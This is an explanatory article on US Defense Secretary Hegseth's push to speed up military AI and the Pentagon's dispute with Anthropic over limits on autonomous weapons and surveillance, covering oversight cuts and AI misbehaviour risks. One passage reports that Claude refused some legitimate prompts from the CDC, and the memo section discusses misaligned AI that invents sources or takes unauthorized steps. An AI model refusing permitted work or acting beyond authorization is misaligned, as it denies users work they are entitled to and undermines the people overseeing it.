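# Pete Hegseth's military AI policy and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

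## Hegseth and the Pentagon's use of AI before the dispute

Pete Hegseth, US Secretary of Defense since January 2025, has ordered the American military to adopt artificial intelligence fast and to buy it without usage limits from the seller. That policy led to a dispute between the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to drop those two restrictions in early 2026, Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, and it lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on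 August 27 that the designation was illegal, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the Pentagon 2-1 on a parallel designation under a different statute. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one. By early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

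Before becoming defense secretary, Hegseth served as an infantry officer in the Army National Guard, with tours at Guantánamo Bay, in Iraq and in Afghanistan, and then spent about a decade at Fox News, where he co-hosted the weekend edition of *Fox & Friends*. Vice President JD Vance broke a tie in the Senate to confirm him, and he took office on January 25, 2025.

Hegseth's earlier writing is about soldiers rather than software, but two arguments from his book *The War on Warriors* (2024) reappeared in his AI policy. He argues in the book that "woke" policy, chiefly diversity programs and the campaign against extremism in the ranks, has made the military weak. He also complains that legal restraints leave American troops "fighting with one hand behind our back", and asks whether the country would do better to win its wars by its own rules. In January 2026, he attacked "woke AI" while announcing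 that the military would adopt Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The AI strategy he issued that month has a subsection, cited by the District Court, that promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

### The rules Hegseth inherited

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows these weapons but requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is broad enough that nobody has to approve each shot, and the judgment may lie in the decision to send a particular weapon to a particular place, for a limited time, against a known class of target.

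Most of the directive's requirements are procedural. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A second review takes place before troops receive the weapon, with the acquisition chief replacing the research chief. The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised defenses that protect bases and ships from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

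All of this is department policy, not statute, so a secretary can have it rewritten. Anthropic's contract terms also ruled out a weapon that the policy permits, an autonomous system that has cleared both reviews and complies with the law of war. This difference has since become more important in practice. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and two months later Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners were already working to a timetable.

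The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI date from February 2020, when Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, adopted them on the advice of a panel of outside technologists. There are five:

- *Responsible*: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how the military develops and uses AI.
- *Equitable*: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
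- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its data sources and design are open to audit.
- *Reliable*: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety and effectiveness within them.
- *Governable*: people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

The principles carry no penalties of their own, so they depend heavily on having staff to apply them. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI. By February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorized posts, according to findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The count does not show whether Hegseth cut the office's staff or inherited the shortage. Either way, a year into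 his term, the Pentagon had few people checking AI even as the number using it grew quickly.

### From Google to Palantir

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to analyze surveillance footage, because it had far more than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner. Thousands of its employees signed a protest letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June 2018, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over as the main industry partner.

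Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the nearest precedent for the Anthropic dispute. It ended quietly, with Google leaving on ethical grounds and the Pentagon finding another supplier. Unlike Google, which gave up the work altogether, Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon with two uses excluded. In February 2025, Google dropped the public pledge it had made after the Maven protests not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

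Palantir's main product for the program is the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor and intelligence data to help commanders find and choose targets. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how it works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The system draws on many data feeds (179 at US Central Command in 2024) and shows them on one map. Computer-vision models scan live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user checks the label, selects the target, and compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says staff used to do this across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

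The best public evidence of the labor this saves comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that, in these exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, this compares an exercise with a war, and it measures efficiency without giving a rate of mistaken targets.

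The Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract for Maven in May 2024, DefenseScoop reported in *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025). A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. An Army official said at the time that the increase came "in anticipation of future demand". The ceiling limits what the Pentagon may order but does not commit it to spend that amount. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026, as the war against Iran drove up use, it had more than 100,000, a senior research official said at a conference that Harper (2026) covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

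In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, which would make it a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management platform. Palantir's wider business with the Pentagon has also grown, sometimes without competitive bidding. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) describes a memo that instructed agencies to find uses for the company's software but did not mention the justification required for no-bid awards.

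### The build-up of 2025

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models joined this work during Hegseth's first year in office. The White House set the direction in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called on the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. For the Pentagon, the plan proposed a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, a list of priority workflows to automate, and agreements giving the military priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. It also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a given output, and that this unpredictability makes such models hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake. Anthropic later based its case against autonomous weapons on much the same point.

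That same month the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had signed in June. The agreements were meant to develop uses for the companies' newest models, especially agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. The sums were again ceilings, and modest for companies of this size. The agreements gave the Pentagon four suppliers on similar footing, at least on paper.

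In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive. The office's head had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. The change put AI policy and the main AI contracts in one chain of command, and it made Michael the official Anthropic would negotiate with over its terms. After Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Its new website lists only two officials, and in November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

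Two smaller ventures from 2025 illustrate how close the military and the industry had become. In the Thunderforge program, which began in March, Scale AI leads a team building AI agents to help military staffs draft and war-game operational plans. In June the Army created Detachment 201, a Reserve unit, and commissioned four technology executives with backgrounds at Palantir, Meta and OpenAI to serve in it as lieutenant colonels.

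### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic got its model onto classified networks before the other three companies, a lead that proved important. These networks are cut off from the public internet, and a model can run on them only inside government-approved systems. Anthropic worked through partners that already had such systems. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in November of that year Palantir announced that it would offer the model on classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to Maven. There Claude could answer analysts' questions in plain language, work through documents and look for patterns in what the computer-vision models had found.

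According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to deploy its models in classified settings. Michael said in 2026, after the dispute began, that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not simply switch on a few other models, because fitting one into a classified system takes a lot of work. This dependence on a single supplier helps explain why a disagreement over two contract clauses became urgent so quickly.

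Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic made for national security users and supplied through its partners' platforms. The District Court's order lists the differences between Claude Gov and the commercial model among the undisputed facts. Anthropic trains both to follow human intentions. The commercial model also has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The equivalent safeguard on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot change what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The difference was apparent in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

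That left the usage policy, the contract terms in which a customer agrees not to use a model for listed purposes. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two restrictions and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

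While they were in force, the government repeatedly approved the company and its product. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude received authorization at FedRAMP High and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the top grades of cloud security for sensitive but unclassified information. The $200 million agreement followed in July, and in August Anthropic announced a deal with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to supply Claude Gov to all three branches.

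A facility clearance covers a company's ownership, management and ability to keep secrets, and a cloud authorization covers the security of the computers on which a model runs. Neither approval covers how Claude behaves when it helps pick a target. But ownership, management and security are among the main concerns of a supply chain risk finding, and the District Court noted that the Pentagon had identified no such risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

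The restrictions became a problem when the Pentagon wanted to make Claude available to many more users. In fall 2025, it began talks with Anthropic about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the internal portal where Pentagon staff use commercial AI models, and told the company it would have to remove the usage limits.

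## Hegseth's case for speed in military AI, and the case against it

The demand that Anthropic remove its usage limits was part of a wider policy, which Hegseth set out on January 9, 2026, in a six-page memo to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders. In the memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he argues that AI will change the character of warfare over the next decade and that private companies are setting the pace. He therefore expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future", which the side that learns fastest will win. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

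He does not define alignment. In AI research, the word refers to whether a system does what the people who build and use it intend. An imperfectly aligned model might invent a source or take a step that nobody authorized. If Hegseth meant this, he was accepting some misbehavior by AI systems in order to move faster. But the word can also mean agreement among offices and their policies. He uses it that way elsewhere in the memo, when he orders the CDAO to ensure that existing AI guidance "aligns" with his directives. If he meant that here, he was only telling the services not to wait until every office agreed. The technical meaning seems likelier in a passage about the risks of fielding AI, though his orders loosen caution about both how AI systems behave and whether offices agree.

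His argument works best for software whose mistakes are easy to fix. If a model fills in a travel form badly, someone can correct the form, and staff who start using the model early learn its weak points sooner. But a commander cannot take back a strike on the wrong vehicle, and Hegseth applies the same rule to both cases. He also names no rival country in the memo and estimates neither of the two risks he compares, so a reader cannot tell how much of its lead the United States would lose by testing for another three months.

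Hegseth had made a similar trade in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of weapons buying that replaced program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives". Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That trade works only if the faults in a hurried purchase are found before troops depend on it. The Pentagon responds to people who want to slow down by saying that rivals will not. Its top AI officer said in September 2026 that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

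### From argument to orders

The memo sets up seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single accountable leader, who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, and each had six months to show a first version to users. Three of them give a fair idea of the range:

- *Swarm Forge* pairs elite combat units with technology developers, who compete to find and test new ways of fighting with AI systems and against them.
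- *Agent Network* develops AI agents to help commanders run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.
- *GenAI.mil* puts commercial models in the hands of about three million military and civilian staff.

The other four cover simulation, deterrence, office agents, and the conversion of technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

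Hegseth also put pressure on everyone outside the seven projects. Each service, combatant command and defense agency had to name three follow-on projects, and the CDAO ranks all the projects by speed and impact. An office that refuses a CDAO request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Planners who hold an exercise without meaningful use of AI can expect a review of its budget.

The CDAO must also arrange with suppliers to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion in future purchases. A "Barrier Removal Board" under Michael meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes contracting, hiring, security authorizations, limits on data sharing, and "test and evaluation and certification".

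The board's power is limited to non-statutory requirements, but that limit does not protect Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons or the 2020 ethical principles. Both are department policy, and the memo exempts neither. Operational testing of major weapons is better protected, at least on paper, because Congress requires it by law.

Critics dispute that testing is a blocker. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) argued in December 2025 that better testing policy could speed up delivery. Program officials had told GAO that problems discovered during testing contributed to delays, and GAO wanted testers to inform designs before they were finished. On this view, Hegseth is right that delivery is slow, but the cause is faults found late, and waiving a late test would avoid the delay without fixing the fault.

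The memo also doesn't require the CDAO to keep a separate count of errors or failures. Hegseth asks for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and "mission impact", and says that usage and impact will mainly decide future funding. Mission impact could capture mistakes, depending on how the CDAO defines it. But a program manager whose budget depends on usage has little reason to volunteer a count of errors.

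### "Woke AI" as a buying rule

The memo also bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". Developers tune every commercial model, which means that after the initial training on a large body of text, they train it further to shape how it answers. Hegseth does not explain how to tell ideological tuning from the ordinary kind. He gave the CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity and make them a primary criterion in purchases, so what the ban means depends on them.

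Hegseth gave his own definition of responsible AI that month, in the speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters where he attacked "woke AI". "Gone are the days of equitable AI", he said, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, published on a Pentagon site. Responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws governing" the department. He also said the military would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

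That last remark is a separate complaint from the one about slanted answers, which a benchmark might catch. A truthful model may still refuse a task, or its seller may forbid the task by contract. Hegseth dealt with sellers' limits through the "any lawful use" clause, which he put in the same paragraph of the memo as the ban on ideological tuning.

His new definition is also narrower than the old one. The 2020 principle against unintended bias could cover political slant, but it also covers an image classifier that performs worse on some people than on others, which matters for targeting regardless of politics. Hegseth's wording omits anything like the principles on auditing a system and being able to switch it off. He does not seem to have withdrawn the 2020 principles, however. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published October 14, 2026, still describes them as the basis of the Pentagon's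 responsible AI work.

In the same speech, Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already objected to xAI's contract in September 2025, citing the antisemitic posts Grok produced that July and Musk's recent role in the government. A serious test of objectivity would have to detect antisemitic output as well as a liberal slant.

### GenAI.mil and its numbers

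The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the only model. Within two weeks, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reported mixed reactions and many questions among staff. Michael later described the launch as a deliberate push past such hesitation. He said in June 2026 that the rules on using AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

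Use of generative AI in the department grew quickly. About 80,000 people there were using it before the portal launched. By February 2026 the portal had passed a million unique users, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, put the figure at 1.7 million, of whom roughly half a million used it nearly every day, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*.

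The official figures are hard to reconcile. In June Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", three times the daily number Mazol gave three months later. Mazol said 1.7 million people had ever used the portal, but in the same week another report cited a senior official who claimed more than two million users in a single week. Officials may be counting accounts in some cases and people in others. Either way, the figures measure adoption, not the quality of the AI's answers. The CDAO says that users have cut many tasks "from months to days", but does not say how it measured this.

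The Pentagon took much longer to field new models than envisaged in the strategy. Hegseth had promised Grok by the end of January, and the Pentagon announced its agreement to add ChatGPT in February. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that both arrived on August 31, 2026, ChatGPT after months of security testing. The delay did not strictly breach the 30-day target, which applies to releases by suppliers already on the system, but it does suggest that security approval held the portal back more than any office concerned with ethics did.

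*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed Pentagon official who said the department was "moving at wartime speed" to adapt faster than its adversaries. The official also said that a choice of models would prevent dependence on one vendor. This second point has some force, because Anthropic's lead on classified networks had created such a dependence.

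The Pentagon plans to put the newest models on its secret and top secret networks too. "AI is getting put into everything," Stanley, the chief AI officer, said in September. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He meant computing power, and he wanted staff to choose models of the right size for each job. That advice is in tension with a strategy that rewards programs for usage.

### Drones and a new command

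Hegseth applied the same thinking to hardware. In July 2025 he signed a memo, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, that let commanders at the rank of colonel buy and test small drones themselves. It also reclassified those drones as consumables, closer to ammunition than to aircraft.

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth went further and proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' separate drone programs. The military case for it is that a force with enough cheap drones can destroy weapons that cost far more. Hegseth compared the drones to the English longbow at Agincourt. The November 30 planning memo, which Vincent obtained, sets deadlines of January 7, 2027, for nominating a commander and October 1, 2027, for a first working capability.

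Congress must authorize a new combatant command. The planners intend to consult Congress on the command's buying powers by the end of December, but they write that if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Former defense officials told The Intercept that the plans are ripe for waste, fraud and abuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Hegseth also announced a study called Project Meridian, led by Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey. Musk's company sells Grok to the Pentagon, and Luckey founded the drone maker Anduril.

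### The cuts to weapons testing

Hegseth had already cut the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation when he listed testing among the blockers. The office oversees realistic tests of whether major new weapons work, and reports to both the secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam.

Hegseth gave his reasons in a May 27 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, ended its contractor support within seven days, and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

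Sources differ on the office's size before Hegseth's order. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times (2025) reported a defense official's count of 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time of the order. On either count, Hegseth ordered the removal of well over half the civilians. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

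The number of weapons programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended. But the remaining staff told auditors that they had taken on more programs than before, often in fields they did not know, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes but concluded that they had also reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

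Military Times reported two facts that bear directly on AI: the office closed its emerging technologies directorate, and as of February 2026 it was monitoring only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a shortcut for fielding new systems quickly. Some of the office's staff feared that the services could use the shortcut to avoid legally required tests.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that former senior officials conceded the cuts could speed up fielding, but objected to losing evaluators who do not answer to the people buying the weapon. The services still have their own test teams, but those teams belong to the organizations that want the program to succeed.

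The Pentagon has said little in reply since the original memo. The GAO report includes no Pentagon comments, and by May 2026 the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing. In August 2026 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth asking for the studies behind both the cuts and the savings figure (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Without those studies, outsiders cannot check his claim that the lost posts were redundant.

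### The office for responsible AI

GAO's October 2026 report covers the people responsible for catching problems specific to AI. Besides finding seven of ten posts unfilled, GAO found that as of April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. Officials from four parts of the department said that during those months they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

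The lapse began before Hegseth took office, and CDAO officials attributed it to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. He is more clearly responsible for the restructuring that followed the CDAO's move under Michael. The officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was under way.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified any operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, so these ten can't be treated as representative. The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before the January strategy, so it describes the conditions in which Hegseth chose to accelerate and can't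 show the results.

The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, a charter for the council and action on staffing, in a short email, but its officials defend the reorganization. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's second-ranking official, said the move under Michael had let the office "move much more quickly" and concentrate on delivery. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", rejecting the idea that responsibility and delivery compete. The Pentagon's own 2022 plan took a similar position, on the grounds that troops adopt a system sooner if they trust it.

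The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, a renaming that did not change any regulation. Stanley called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and said existing programs would continue without interruption. Savan Kong, formerly the Pentagon's chief experience officer, objected to the removal of staff details from the office's website, telling Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

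### How to tell whether speed has cost reliability

GAO found a higher risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of it. A lack of documented faults would not prove Hegseth right, because a testing office with fewer staff and fewer weapons to oversee will document fewer faults even if the weapons are getting worse. The office's unclassified annual reports are the obvious place to look for faults, but according to Warren and Norcross, all of them had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026.

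For Maven, the most useful figures would be how often the software marks the wrong object in the field, before and after each update, and how often the person checking it notices. If Hegseth is right that learning speed matters most, error rates should fall faster in programs that update their models every month than in those that update once a year.

For weapons, Congress could compare the 15 middle-tier programs that the testing office watched with the 95 or so that it did not, and ask how many in each group needed repairs, restrictions or withdrawal within two years of fielding. The comparison would have to account for the fact that the office may have chosen to watch riskier programs. Congress could test the claim about blockers more directly by matching the Barrier Removal Board's waivers to faults found later in the same systems. For GenAI.mil, auditors could have specialists check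 a sample of finished work.

Hegseth argues that waiting leads to deaths and lost advantage. Evidence for this would be systems that spent months in testing and came out no better, while troops who needed them went without. His critics would also need to accept that such cases count against their position.

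## Whether an AI company may limit lawful military use

In his January 9 strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract that buys AI services. Such a clause lets the Pentagon use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the seller objects. The order covers both chatbots that draft travel forms and models that help find targets, but Hegseth did not say whether officials had to reopen existing contracts. When LexBlog analyzed the memo, the Pentagon had not yet published the clause's wording.

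### Three months of talks

Anthropic had heard the demand in fall 2025, after Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work and read the suppliers' contracts. "There's 25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do," he told Pirate Wires (2026). He said one term barred the military from using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He set out to renegotiate with every supplier.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael argued over these by email from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, and traded draft contract language. On January 15, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the military operates. According to the U.S. District Court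 for the Northern District of California, he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The emails became public in a court filing, and Dellinger (2026) published them in July in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also wrote that the Pentagon sees "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons, which is why the missile defense exceptions Anthropic was willing to write did not satisfy him.

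The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that financial disclosures show Michael, a negotiator in the dispute, held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. This does not prove that the stock influenced him, but it is a reason to check his account against other evidence, especially on two points that Anthropic denies.

### The missile question and the Maduro raid

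Michael says he asked Anthropic about a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human. He says the company agreed this might be an exception but told him to call each time he needed one. An Anthropic spokesman called the claim "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defense. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. Albergotti (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

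The Pentagon's accounts differ on details. Michael told the court that the exchange took place on December 4. A defense official who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) placed it in January and described a single intercontinental ballistic missile. The Pentagon and Anthropic may both be remembering something real. An executive could have said "call us" about unforeseen cases while the company's lawyers were drafting an exception for missile defense. But only the drafts would have bound anyone, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a say in operations beyond its usage policy.

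Michael's better argument is that he "can't know every exception for a three-million-person department". He agrees that Anthropic granted exceptions for missile defense and for a laser that shoots down drone swarms. His argument doesn't depend on the phone call, and he would have the same problem even if Anthropic's version of the meeting were entirely correct.

The other dispute concerns the US raid in January 2026 that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The military used Palantir software that runs on Claude. Afterward an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role, and a Palantir executive, alarmed by the question, told the Pentagon. Michael called this the "trigger point" in the talks. He says Anthropic implied that it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail that would stop an operation. Anthropic says it had only routine technical discussions with its partners.

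Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use it had asked about. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the government does not dispute this. Anthropic could not see or switch off Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so any threat would have had to rest on the contract.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. Amodei repeated that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defense.

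Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

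Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Each threat rests on a factual finding about the same product, and it is hard to see how both findings could be true, even if the Pentagon did not mean to carry out both threats.

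At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. The talks continued. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Days later he posted that there was no active negotiation, Fortune (2026) reported.

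### Hegseth's argument about who decides

Americans elect the president and Congress, who set the limits on the armed forces through law and command, but they do not elect software suppliers. Hegseth argued on February 27 that the military should not answer to "unelected tech executives", and that Anthropic's real aim was a veto over operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the point more carefully in a response the institute published. He granted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

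Contract limits are also ambiguous. An officer planning a strike would have to know whether a weapon that picks its own targets after launch counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", and the supplier might read the phrase differently. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers if each had its own list of forbidden uses, because commanders would have to remember which model they could use for what. A future supplier might also forbid the use of its model to support a particular ally or war.

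The Pentagon's reliance on Claude made this a practical worry. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defense leaders realized that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they could lose access. A supplier in that position has leverage even if it never interferes with an operation, because it can threaten to end the contract.

But "veto" poorly describes Anthropic's two restrictions, which were already in the terms when the Pentagon signed its 2025 agreement and left it free to use another company's model for the excluded jobs. Dependence on one supplier is the more serious complaint, but having more suppliers would solve that, and Hegseth said on February 24 that he already had them.

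### Anthropic's reasons for the two restrictions

Amodei objected to letting today's leading models choose and attack targets with no human involved, because he considered them "simply not reliable enough". He supported partly autonomous weapons like those Ukraine uses, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models' reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

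A manufacturer usually knows better than the buyer how its product fails, so the Pentagon would be unwise to ignore a warning from one. But a warning is different from a prohibition, and Hegseth could answer that the Pentagon has its own reviews and tests for autonomous weapons, and that the military should decide when a system has passed. That answer is less reassuring than it would have been in 2024, because he has since cut the testing office.

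The restriction also seems to have hardly hindered the military so far. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other leading model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Hegseth's supporters can reply that, for the same reason, the danger Anthropic described is just as remote.

The case against mass surveillance is different, because a more reliable model would make the problem worse. Amodei argued that AI-driven surveillance threatens basic liberties, and that where it is legal, this is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. That is a political judgment, on which a technology company has no special expertise. Anthropic's secondary concern was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

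Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Amodei called the choice of contractors "the Department's prerogative" and promised a smooth handover. If Hegseth had simply ended the contract, the argument over vendor limits would have ended without either side giving way.

### Does the law already forbid it?

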